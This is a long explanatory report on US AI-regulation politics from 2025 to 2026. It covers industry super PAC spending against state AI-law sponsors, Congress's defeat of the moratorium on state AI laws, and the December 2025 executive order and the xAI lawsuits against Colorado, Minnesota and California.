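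Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech he told the two big AI companies that he would not take his cues from either on protecting children, jobs and the environment. Rogelberg reports that Lasher promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. If Leading the Future wanted to keep a supporter of strict AI rules out of the seat, it failed, though it did keep out the supporter with the most technical knowledge and the strongest personal commitment to the subject, which could matter when Congress drafts a law.

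### Scott Wiener's race in San Francisco

Wiener, who had done more than Bores to bring about state frontier AI laws, also ran for Congress in 2026, for Nancy Pelosi's seat in San Francisco. Leading the Future did not target him. Citation Needed records that the network spent $8.2 million opposing Democrats and nothing opposing Republicans. It gives the same $8.2 million figure for spending against Bores, which leaves no significant sum for opposing Wiener.

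AI money did enter Wiener's race, but it helped him. Abundant Future, a super PAC that received $500,000 from Public First Action, spent $888,000 against Saikat Chakrabarti, a left-wing rival, according to White. Chakrabarti lost in the June primary, where candidates of all parties compete for two places on the November ballot. Those places went to Wiener and Connie Chan, another Democrat.

Abundant Future's backers included Larsen and Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator. Tan was therefore helping a legislator whose bill his company had fought, which makes the race hard to read as a contest over AI law. The most likely explanation is that San Francisco's business donors cared more about keeping out Chakrabarti, whom White describes as socialist-leaning, than about AI.

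Leading the Future has not explained why it attacked Bores and spared Wiener. Wiener was an established state senator with a long record, so attacking him would have cost more and been less likely to succeed. Bores was one of several little-known candidates in a crowded field, so he was likely to lose anyway, and the network could claim credit. White describes the crypto industry using this method in 2024, when it won a few prominent primaries early and then used them as a warning to other candidates. If Leading the Future reasoned the same way, it chose Bores because he was easy to beat as well as important to AI law.

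### Doug Fiefia in Utah

Fiefia, a member of the Utah House, sponsored an AI transparency bill that the White House had pressed him to drop. He won his Republican primary for the state Senate the same day Bores lost. Axios reports that he had spent months openly defying the administration on AI safety, and that he made AI super PACs and "tech oligarch money" a theme of his campaign.

Fiefia's victory is important because he is a Republican. Bores could expect Democratic voters to sympathise with a candidate whom Trump's donors were attacking, but Fiefia had to win over Republicans while at odds with a Republican White House. He told Axios that he would keep working on the same issues even if he changed chambers.

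Fiefia's win is weak evidence of how well a candidate can survive heavy spending, because the amount spent in his race is unclear. Utah was among the eight states where Leading the Future backed Republican legislators through its nonprofit without disclosing the amounts. Fiefia may have faced a large campaign, a small one or only the prospect of one. State Senate primaries also have far fewer voters than congressional ones, and local reputation matters more in them.

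### Meta's money in Illinois and Texas

Meta's Illinois committee, Making Our Tomorrow, reported five batches of spending between 5 March and 16 March, the day before the state's primary. The spending totaled about $286,000, or about $71,000 for each of the committee's four races if Meta divided the money evenly. Meta gave its Texas committee $1.37 million on 23 February, about a week before that state's primary.

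These sums don't show whether Meta got what it wanted, because *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* lists the amounts without naming the candidates or giving their results. It would also be hard to credit Meta's spending for a win in either state if its candidates were already favourites.

Illinois enacted its frontier AI law, which requires audits, less than four months after the primary. Meta's spending evidently did not deter legislators from taking up the subject. However, they had little to fear from voting for the bill, because OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. Any effect on the makeup of the legislature would come no earlier than January 2027, when new members elected in 2026 would take their seats.

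Michigan Public reports that Google and Meta are both backing a super PAC that focuses on California legislative races. This is the clearest sign so far that Google has moved from lobbying into spending on the elections of state lawmakers, who will decide whether to strengthen SB 53.

### Were other sponsors deterred?

Both camps expected the New York race to influence other politicians. White told Michigan Public that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law and that the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was warning politicians not to push AI regulation without the industry's input, while Public First was promising to support those who did.

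Bores warned during the campaign that the attacks would deter other state lawmakers and members of Congress, according to Brown and colleagues. He had an obvious interest in saying so, since a bigger threat made his candidacy matter more to donors. If he was right, his defeat should have discouraged others, but he called AI "the fight of our time" when he conceded, and Lasher and Fiefia also said publicly that they would carry on.

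These statements are better evidence of what the three men want voters to believe than of how legislators in general have reacted. All three had already built campaigns partly on AI rules or on independence from AI money, so backing down would have embarrassed them. A legislator who decided against sponsoring a bill because of what happened to Bores would have no reason to announce it, so the record is likely to leave out legislators who were deterred.

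A proper test would compare legislators who had reason to fear an attack with similar ones who did not, and count the bills each group introduced, weakened or dropped. These three candidates can't provide that comparison. They belonged to different parties and ran for different offices in different states. Only one faced a large, measurable attack, and more money went to defending him than to defeating him.

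This could encourage or deter future sponsors. They might conclude that an attack by the industry brings fame, donations and $13 million or more of spending in their defense. But Kovacevich doubted that another battle like it was coming, and few state legislators can count on supporters with that much money. Most would face the threat in their own re-election campaigns, with little national attention, so $71,000 of mailers in a local race could frighten them more than $8.2 million of advertising in Manhattan.

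## Why did Congress reject a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025?

The moratorium was part of a budget bill on which Republican leaders had almost no votes to spare, and a small group of Republican senators joined the Democrats in opposing the moratorium. It would have suspended state laws on child safety, deepfakes and musicians' voices as well as laws on frontier models, so people with little interest in AI catastrophes also opposed it. A second attempt failed in December 2025, when Republican leaders couldn't add preemption of state laws to the annual defence bill. Many of the people who defeated the moratorium still wanted a federal law that would override state laws on some terms.

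### The ten-year ban in the House budget bill

In May 2025, House Republicans put the moratorium into H.R. 1, the "One Big Beautiful Bill", which dealt mainly with taxes, health spending and immigration. Brett Guthrie, chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said the language came from Representative Jay Obernolte of California and members of the House AI Task Force, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025). The committee voted 29–24 to advance the communications part of the bill, according to the action sheet for its *Full Committee Markup* (2025). A Democratic attempt to remove the moratorium failed by the same margin.

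The bill would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. States could still have passed such laws. The definition of an automated decision system was broad. It included any process based on statistical modelling or data analytics whose score or recommendation materially influenced a human decision, so an ordinary credit score would probably have qualified.

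The moratorium's main exemption was narrow. It covered only state laws whose primary purpose and effect was to make AI easier to deploy or to streamline procedures for adopting it. Such a law also could not impose design, performance, documentation, liability or similar requirements on AI, unless federal law imposed them or a general law applied them equally to comparable systems without AI. Any fee had to be reasonable and based on cost. A law had to meet all of these conditions, so an ordinary consumer protection law would not have qualified, because its primary purpose is not to ease the use of AI. A state would have had to argue instead that such a law did not regulate AI.

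The bill separately exempted any provision "to the extent that" breaking it carried a criminal penalty. The drafters added this exemption and the reference to interstate commerce shortly before the House vote, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. The vote was on the whole budget package, so it doesn't show that a majority supported the moratorium. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted yes, later said she hadn't known the moratorium was in the bill.

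### What the ban would have done to SB 53 and the RAISE Act

President Trump signed H.R. 1 on 4 July 2025. If the bill had still included the House ban, California could not have enforced SB 53's main duties until July 2035, although the law was due to take effect in January 2026. The ban would have covered the law's requirements for safety frameworks, risk summaries and incident reports because they are documentation requirements specific to AI and are not meant to speed its deployment. The ban's criminal exemption would not have applied, because SB 53 relies on civil penalties.

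California might have argued that SB 53 regulates companies, not their models. That argument would have been weak for the frameworks, which describe how a company tests and protects its models, but stronger for the whistleblower protections, which govern how an employer treats its staff. The state's plan for a public computing cluster would have survived because it does not restrict anyone's AI.

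New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while the Senate was considering the moratorium. The House's version of the moratorium would have blocked both the safety documents required by that bill and its ban on risky releases. It would also have blocked the milder version that Governor Hochul later negotiated, because it covered strict and light rules alike. Illinois could not have enforced its audit requirement, due in 2028, for the first seven years.

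Because the moratorium exempted criminal laws, California could have avoided it by making it a crime for a company to break its published safety framework. The exemption would have given states a reason to bring back criminal penalties, even though the industry had fought hard against the perjury penalties in SB 1047.

### Why the Senate tied the ban to broadband money

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Republicans held 53 seats, so they would have needed at least seven Democrats to pass a moratorium as an ordinary bill. They instead used reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass by simple majority. The Byrd Rule excludes provisions from reconciliation bills if their budgetary effect is merely incidental to their policy purpose. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on which provisions break the rule, and waiving it takes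 60 votes.

Because a ban on enforcing state laws doesn't directly raise or spend federal money, the House text paired it with $500 million for AI systems at the Department of Commerce. Obernolte argued that the ban was needed to "safeguard" that investment (Inside Global Tech, *House Republicans Push for 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*, 2025). The connection was weak because a California rule about safety frameworks would hardly have affected the department's purchase of new software.

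In June, Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a different version. It offered states $500 million through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme on the condition that they pause AI regulation, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025). Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) explains that the House's direct ban would probably have violated the Byrd Rule, and that tying the pause to federal spending made a favourable ruling easier to get.

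But BEAD already had $42.45 billion, most of it promised to states for rural internet access. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025) reported that Cruz's text would let the Commerce Department take back existing grants from states that regulated AI. Cruz insisted that only the new $500 million was at stake. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in a legal commentary on the bill, concluded that a court would most likely read the text as covering all $42.45 billion.

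The parliamentarian cleared the provision around 21 June, then reopened her review and asked for a rewrite, according to Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025). A day later she approved it on the condition that it apply only to the new money (Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause*, 2025).

This ruling let the moratorium proceed but greatly weakened it. The $500 million in new money was about 1 percent of the existing programme's funding. Divided equally among the 50 states, it would have given each $10 million, which California or New York could easily have refused. Supporters therefore had to choose between a strong ban that might break the Senate's rules and a permissible one that the most important states could ignore. Tying the moratorium to broadband funding also lost them support from rural-state Republicans who feared for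 their grants.

### The five-year compromise

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was one of the moratorium's most important critics. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a shorter moratorium with more exemptions. Its full text is in the Congressional Record (2025).

| | House bill, May | Senate committee text, June | Cruz–Blackburn amendment, 30 June |
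|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| States affected | All | States in the BEAD broadband programme, with the extent disputed | States that accepted part of a new $500 million |
| Link to federal spending | $500 million for AI at the Commerce Department | Broadband grants | The new $500 million, with a disputed risk to older grants |

The amendment exempted general laws on subjects such as deceptive business practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's voice or likeness. It also fixed the problem with the House exemption by no longer requiring a law to promote AI to qualify. However, an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and the amendment dropped the House's exemption for criminal penalties.

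Blackburn had negotiated the exemption to save laws like Tennessee's, but it wasn't clear that the wording would save them. EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group, objected that laws protecting people from AI often have to burden AI. A company sued under a child-safety law could have argued that the burden was undue, and the state would have had to defend the law in court before the law could protect anyone.

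Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said the amendment could still put all $42.45 billion at risk, which Cruz denied (Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025)). The text partly supports her claim. If a state took any of the new money and then broke the pause, the Commerce Department could withdraw "grant funds awarded" to it, a phrase that isn't limited to the new grants. But the pause would not have bound a state that refused the new money. California could have kept its older grants and SB 53 by turning down its share, whereas the House version gave it no choice.

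Blackburn withdrew her support on the evening of 30 June. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium from Bill*, she said the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She then joined Cantwell in proposing to delete the whole section.

Cruz told the Senate that the compromise would have passed easily and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement" the night before. He blamed its collapse on outside opponents, including China, Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader and transgender groups. He didn't mention the Republican governors who had campaigned against it. He withdrew the compromise and suggested that the Senate delete the section by voice vote, since many colleagues would prefer not to vote on it. Blackburn asked for a roll call anyway. In the early hours of 1 July, the Senate voted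 99–1 to delete the section.

### Why 99–1 overstates the opposition

By the time of the vote, nobody was still fighting for the moratorium. Even Cruz voted to delete it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against deletion. A senator who supported preemption gained nothing by voting to keep the moratorium, and risked an attack advertisement about siding with technology companies against children.

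The real division was probably much closer. News From The States' *Changes made to AI moratorium amid bill's vote-a-rama* reported that Republicans Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, Jerry Moran of Kansas and Josh Hawley of Missouri were likely to oppose the moratorium. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus had joined them, the motion to delete it would have failed on a 50–50 tie, so Blackburn would have been the deciding vote. This count assumes that no other Republican was undecided, but it explains why Cruz gave up once he lost her support and why he had been willing to halve the moratorium's length to win her over.

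The dispute also put the wider budget bill at risk for Republican leaders. The Senate passed the bill 51–50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, and the House accepted the Senate's version 218–214 (Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*). Trump's tax cuts mattered far more to the party than a rule about state AI laws, so it made little sense to keep a provision that might lose the bill even one vote.

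Blackburn did not object to preemption in principle. She told MeriTalk that Congress could not block the states "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and online privacy. She almost certainly disliked a patchwork of state laws too, given the title of the AI bill she later introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos*. Cantwell said after the vote that senators could now work on a national AI framework, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Both objected to displacing state laws before Congress had written replacements.

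The vote is even weaker evidence of support for frontier safety laws. On the Senate floor, Blackburn talked about children, entertainers, broadcasters and authors. Cantwell mentioned robocalls, deepfakes and autonomous vehicles in her statement, but neither senator mentioned catastrophic risk. A ban that covered only laws like SB 53 would not have threatened protections in any of the areas they named and might have met much less resistance.

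### Who lobbied for and against it

OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz supported a federal moratorium. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Cruz that it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation" (PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Microsoft also favoured a single federal approach, according to MarketBeat. Cruz's committee promoted endorsements from the Consumer Technology Association, which wanted the moratorium to last the full ten years, and the Club for Growth, a conservative group that campaigns for lower taxes and lighter regulation (Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*). INCOMPAS (2025), a trade association for internet and network companies, said the broadband money and a national AI framework reinforce each other.

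The industry was divided. Dario Amodei of Anthropic opposed the ten-year moratorium in a New York Times essay in June, calling it too blunt, and asked for a federal transparency standard.

Federal lobbying reports, like California's, don't divide a company's quarterly total by bill, so they don't show what any company spent on the moratorium. A quarterly total for Meta or Microsoft would include its lobbying on taxes, trade and many other issues.

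Super PACs played no part in the July vote. Leading the Future launched in August, after the Senate had removed the moratorium. The defeat gave the industry an obvious reason to try elections as well as lobbying, but the donors may already have been planning Leading the Future. They already had Fairshake as a model.

State officials were probably the most effective opponents because so many of them were Republicans. PBS reports that Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, led a majority of Republican governors in signing a letter to Congress opposing the ban. Forty state attorneys general also opposed it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025). Their opposition made it hard for Cruz to present the dispute as one between Washington and liberal states.

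Parents whose children had died after online harms also appealed to senators. Their case was especially hard for Republicans to dismiss, and it did not depend on predictions about future models. Outside Congress, the conservative lawyer Mike Davis helped lead a campaign by populist Republicans who distrusted large technology companies (MarketBeat's *How a GOP rift over tech regulation doomed a ban*). Groups with narrower concerns also joined the opposition, including Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which worried that states would lose their rules on driverless cars (the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*).

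### The case for a pause, and the case against

Supporters had a reasonable argument about timing. State legislatures were considering hundreds of AI bills in 2025 and had enacted dozens in two years. Once states have built agencies and companies have reorganised around their rules, those rules become harder to replace with a national law. A pause would have given Congress time to write one. *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that supporters made this point when the House passed the bill. Supporters also argued that lighter regulation would help American companies stay ahead of China. Obernolte could cite some Democratic sympathy, since Governor Jared Polis of Colorado had reportedly backed a shorter moratorium.

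The argument for a pause would have been stronger if the pause had ended when Congress passed a law, or had lasted only a year or two. The House text gave Congress no deadline and guaranteed companies ten years without most state rules. That would have removed much of the industry's reason to accept federal duties, because any new law would have added to companies' obligations. Guthrie conceded at the committee meeting that Congress had not yet done its work on a national standard, though he hoped it would.

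Blackburn made the best case against the moratorium in her floor speech. She listed bills on online privacy and AI imitation that Congress had failed to pass, and said the states had acted while Congress had not. Those failures undermine the promise behind a moratorium, that a federal replacement will arrive before people are harmed. They don't prove that state laws are well designed or that 50 versions are better than one.

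Populist Republicans and Democrats both opposed the moratorium, though they agreed on little else. Some wanted to protect conservatives from technology companies, others wanted stronger consumer protection, and many governors wanted to keep their powers. Such an alliance is good at stopping a bill but may split in a vote on what should replace it.

### H.R. 5388 and the defence bill

Supporters soon tried again with a separate bill, H.R. 5388, which Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced on 16 September 2025. The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025) combined a national framework and a federal plan for AI leadership with a temporary moratorium on certain state laws. Congress Docket's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025) shows that by 19 December the bill had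 been referred to twelve committees but had gone no further. With so many committees able to examine it, the bill had little chance of moving quickly.

In November, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military policy. Congress has passed it every year for more than six decades, so members often try to attach unrelated measures that could not pass alone. On 18 November, Trump called for a single federal AI standard and suggested putting it in the defence bill or passing it separately. A week later, a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress in opposition.

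The defence bill avoided the Byrd Rule but brought back the 60-vote requirement, so Republicans needed at least seven Democrats in the Senate, and more if Hawley and others refused again. Many Democrats might have accepted preemption in exchange for strong federal duties on AI companies, but Republican leaders did not bring such a deal to a vote. Members who cared mainly about the military also had good reason to leave out a provision whose opponents could delay the whole bill.

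On 2 December, Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said that the defence bill was not the best place for preemption and that Republicans would look for another. The final text, released five days later, did not include preemption. Neither chamber voted on the proposal, so there is no roll-call record of its support.

Leading the Future already existed by then, and its nonprofit was advertising for a national framework. The network had threatened Alex Bores but had not yet spent anything against him or defeated anyone, so members of Congress had little more than its announcements to judge it by. Its money could not win enough Senate votes in a few weeks. On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. In June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which opened with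 federal rules for frontier AI (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

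## Can the White House block state AI laws without Congress?

A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. The order that President Trump signed on 11 December 2025 directed federal agencies to sue states, restrict their grants and argue that existing federal law overrides some state AI laws. A year later, the administration's clearest gain is in Colorado, where legislators replaced the state's AI law while xAI and the Justice Department were challenging it in court. Nobody appears to have sued over California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act.

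### Why an executive order cannot void a state law

The Supremacy Clause places the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state law. It doesn't mention presidential orders, and Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* explains that an order cannot preempt state law on its own. A president can direct agencies to use powers Congress has given them, and a valid agency rule can displace state law. Otherwise, a state law remains enforceable until a court blocks it, the state changes it or Congress overrides it.

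*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the order's full text in the Federal Register, commits the administration to work with Congress on a "minimally burdensome national standard" and presents the other measures as a stopgap, to apply only so far as existing law allows. A developer that stopped publishing its safety framework because of the order would have no defence if California sued.

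### What the order told each agency to do

Section 3 of the order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. The attorney general created the task force on 9 January 2026 in a memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), and drew its members from the Civil Division, the Solicitor General's office and other parts of the Justice Department. This section has the firmest legal basis of any part of the order because the department can already go to court, though it still has to persuade a judge.

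In November, the Justice Department announced an AI task force separate from the one that challenges state laws. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes it as coordinating criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. Its stated concern is manipulation of the technology by "bad actors at home or abroad", according to *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (Bonk, 2026).

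Section 4 of the order gave the Commerce Department until 11 March 2026 to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. The list had to include laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs" and laws that may violate the First Amendment by compelling disclosures. The second category could include SB 53 and the RAISE Act, since both mostly require disclosures. The order cites the department's existing authority over telecommunications policy, but the list would have no legal force. Commerce had still not published it in late April, according to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

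That delay held up two other parts of the order. Under section 5, states with laws on the list would lose access to the remaining "non-deployment funds" in BEAD, the federal broadband programme. These funds are for purposes other than building networks, and Commerce could not withhold them under this section without a list. Section 5 also told all federal agencies to consider attaching similar conditions to their discretionary grants. A state that already had an offending law could keep its grant by agreeing not to enforce the law during the grant period.

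Section 6 required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Of the order's instructions, this one most directly threatens SB 53 and the RAISE Act. However, the FCC's 90-day period starts only when Commerce publishes its list. The order also cites no statute giving the FCC power over AI models, although it cites one for the broadband conditions and another for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

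Section 7 required the FTC to issue a statement by 11 March explaining when its ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. The commission voted 2–0 to publish a proposed version and took comments until 31 July (FTC, 2026). It does not appear to have published a final version.

Section 8 asked two White House advisers to draft a bill that would preempt conflicting state laws. The bill could not override otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centres (apart from general permitting reforms), or a state's own purchase and use of AI. The advisers could add other exceptions. These limits apply only to the proposed bill, not to lawsuits the Justice Department may bring.

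### The legal theories and their weak points

The order's complaint that states regulate "beyond State borders" refers to the dormant Commerce Clause, the doctrine Andreessen Horowitz used against SB 1047. The main obstacle to this argument is still the Supreme Court's 2023 decision on California's pork rules, which rejected the idea that a state law is invalid simply because it affects business elsewhere. SB 53 applies equally to companies inside and outside California, so a challenger would probably have to show that it places an excessive burden on interstate trade. That is hard to show because the law mostly requires disclosure.

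An existing federal law can preempt a state law only if the two conflict. No federal frontier safety law exists to create such a conflict, so the FTC has tried to find one in its general ban on deception. Steptoe describes the starting premise as the idea that people generally use AI to get accurate answers. Under this argument, a company that secretly steers a model away from accuracy deceives its customers. If a state law forces the company to do this, it cannot obey both the state and the FTC, and federal law prevails.

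Disclosure could remove that conflict. Arnold & Porter (2026) explain that the proposed policy targets "undisclosed objectives", so a company could follow the state law and tell its users. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that the FTC cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has left alone, and that making the commission a judge of accuracy would itself violate the First Amendment (EFF, 2026). In its own comment, EPIC (2026) denies that obeying a state AI law could amount to deception. The policy statement would also be guidance, not a rule, so it would carry little weight against a state statute. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require companies to change their models' answers, so the FTC's theory would barely apply to them anyway.

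The First Amendment is a more plausible threat to the frontier laws. Manatt expects the government to argue that a model's output is speech and that state safeguards restrict it because of its content. The natural argument against SB 53 is that it forces companies to speak about catastrophic risk. Courts usually let states require businesses to disclose facts, but a risk assessment also contains opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech. SB 53's defenders would have to distinguish safety plans for a commercial product from opinions on controversial speech. That distinction seems reasonable, but it is unclear whether courts would accept it.

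Conditions on federal grants don't invalidate a state law, because a state can give up the money and keep the law. But Congress decides what those conditions are, and an agency can add only those the statute permits. The Senate rejected the moratorium, which would have used broadband money in this way, and that makes it harder to argue that the Commerce Department already had this power. The rejection doesn't settle the question, because courts are cautious about drawing conclusions from failed bills.

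### Colorado's law and xAI's lawsuit

Colorado's 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, required companies to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" when they used AI for decisions such as hiring, lending and student admissions. It did not regulate frontier safety. *Colorado's AI Reset* (Priebe and Riley, 2026) traces the law's design to the European Union's AI Act. The Colorado law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026.

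xAI sued on 9 April. On 24 April the Justice Department moved to join the case, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department relied on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) objected that the law required companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes by race and sex, while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Gibson (2026), in *xAI v. Weiser*, summarises the reasoning. Systems inevitably produce some disparities, so companies that fear liability will adjust them until the groups' results match. On this view the state is pushing companies to treat people differently by race or sex. The argument would be useless against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which don't regulate discrimination.

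On 27 April, a magistrate judge paused enforcement of Colorado's AI bias law without ruling on the merits of the challenge, after the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined xAI in requesting the pause. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the pause protects companies from both investigations and penalties. It lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block the law, and it also covers any replacement passed in the same legislative session.

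Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law drops the duty of care and the required impact assessments. Companies must instead tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them, explain an unfavourable result, and offer human review where commercially reasonable. The attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, although the pause may delay enforcement.

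How long the pause lasts depends on an ambiguous deadline. The US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) gave xAI 28 days to file its request after "final adoption of rulemaking implementing SB24-205 or any legislation that may replace" it. Davis Wright Tremaine counted the 28 days from the new statute, which put the deadline at 11 June. But if they run from the rules implementing that statute, which are not due until 1 January 2027, xAI might not have to file until early 2027. The court does not appear to have ruled on an injunction by December 2026. EPIC thinks the new statute may have removed the basis for some or all of xAI's claims.

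Squire Patton Boggs (2026) attributes the push for a replacement partly to pressure from the Trump administration. The timing supports this, since Polis signed the new law less than three weeks after the Justice Department intervened. But Polis had called the original law complex when he signed it and soon formed a group to revise it. xAI (2026) says in its complaint that Polis, Weiser and several members of Congress asked for a delay in May 2025. Polis had also supported the moratorium in Congress. The administration probably sped up a retreat that Colorado's leaders already wanted, and it could expect more resistance in California or New York.

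### Other lawsuits, and the frontier laws nobody has challenged

xAI also brought the two other main cases, against Minnesota and California. None of the three has produced a ruling that a state AI law is invalid.

| State | What the law does | Federal involvement | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Regulated discrimination by AI systems; now replaced by notice and review rights | Justice Department moved to join xAI's suit | Enforcement paused since 27 April; no injunction ruling |
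| Minnesota | Bans AI tools that add realistic nudity to images of people | Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI | Court refused an injunction on 4 September; xAI appealed |
| California | Requires developers to publish summaries of their training data | None reported | Court refused an injunction on 5 March; xAI appealed |

The Minnesota case shows that the administration is willing to oppose a state law with wide public appeal. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets it argue a position without becoming a party. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) presents the September decision as a victory for the state, but the ruling was narrow. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*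 explains that the judge relied mainly on xAI's delay, since the company sued nearly three months after the law passed and days before it took effect. The judge did not consider whether the ban violated the First Amendment.

California's training-data case is more relevant to frontier safety because it concerns a disclosure law and the judge did consider xAI's chances of winning. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", so a company with better evidence might succeed. The case was before the federal appeals court by late April, according to Cooper and colleagues, and the court's decision could affect any later challenge to SB 53.

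Manatt names SB 53 as a possible target of the task force, but the government has good reasons to hesitate. Anthropic endorsed the law, and OpenAI has asked California to strengthen it, so the government would struggle to show that leading developers find it too burdensome. xAI may be less interested in challenging SB 53 than in pursuing its other cases, because Elon Musk supported the stricter SB 1047. New York's and Illinois's laws don't take effect until January 2027, but Colorado's experience shows that a challenger can sue before a law takes effect.

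### Pressure on Utah

In Utah, the White House pressed the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia to drop his AI transparency bill. The litigation task force could not have sued over a bill that had not become law. The order's only formal threat at that stage was its instruction to consider withholding some grants from states that enacted conflicting laws.

Informal pressure of this kind probably works best on Republicans, who have more to lose by opposing a Republican president. Fiefia openly resisted it, but the White House may have influenced his colleagues, since Utah still hasn't joined the three states with frontier safety laws. This is weak evidence, because most state bills fail for ordinary reasons.

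The order did not stop state legislation generally. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (June 2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the president's warning. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed his order, and Illinois enacted its audit requirement the following July.

### The March recommendation and the June order

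In March 2026, the White House released a legislative framework asking Congress for the power that the December order could not create. The framework changes no state law unless Congress acts. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) treats the Colorado intervention as part of the same policy. The December order did not list frontier safety among the subjects that the drafters should leave to the states. A bill that followed those instructions could therefore displace SB 53's main duties while preserving state laws that protect children.

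Trump's 2 June order addressed frontier models more directly, asking developers to submit some of their most advanced systems to federal agencies 30 days before release. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a review focused on national security and cyber threats. Participation is voluntary (PBS News, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, 2026). The government already had similar agreements with major developers, under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

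Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the executive order on 21 May but withdrew it because he feared it would harm American competitiveness. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) likewise attributes the delay to concerns about regulation. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes 90 days of mandatory testing in the earlier draft, whereas Crowell & Moring call the two versions similar. Making mandatory testing voluntary would be a large change, so the claim that the draft required it is doubtful.

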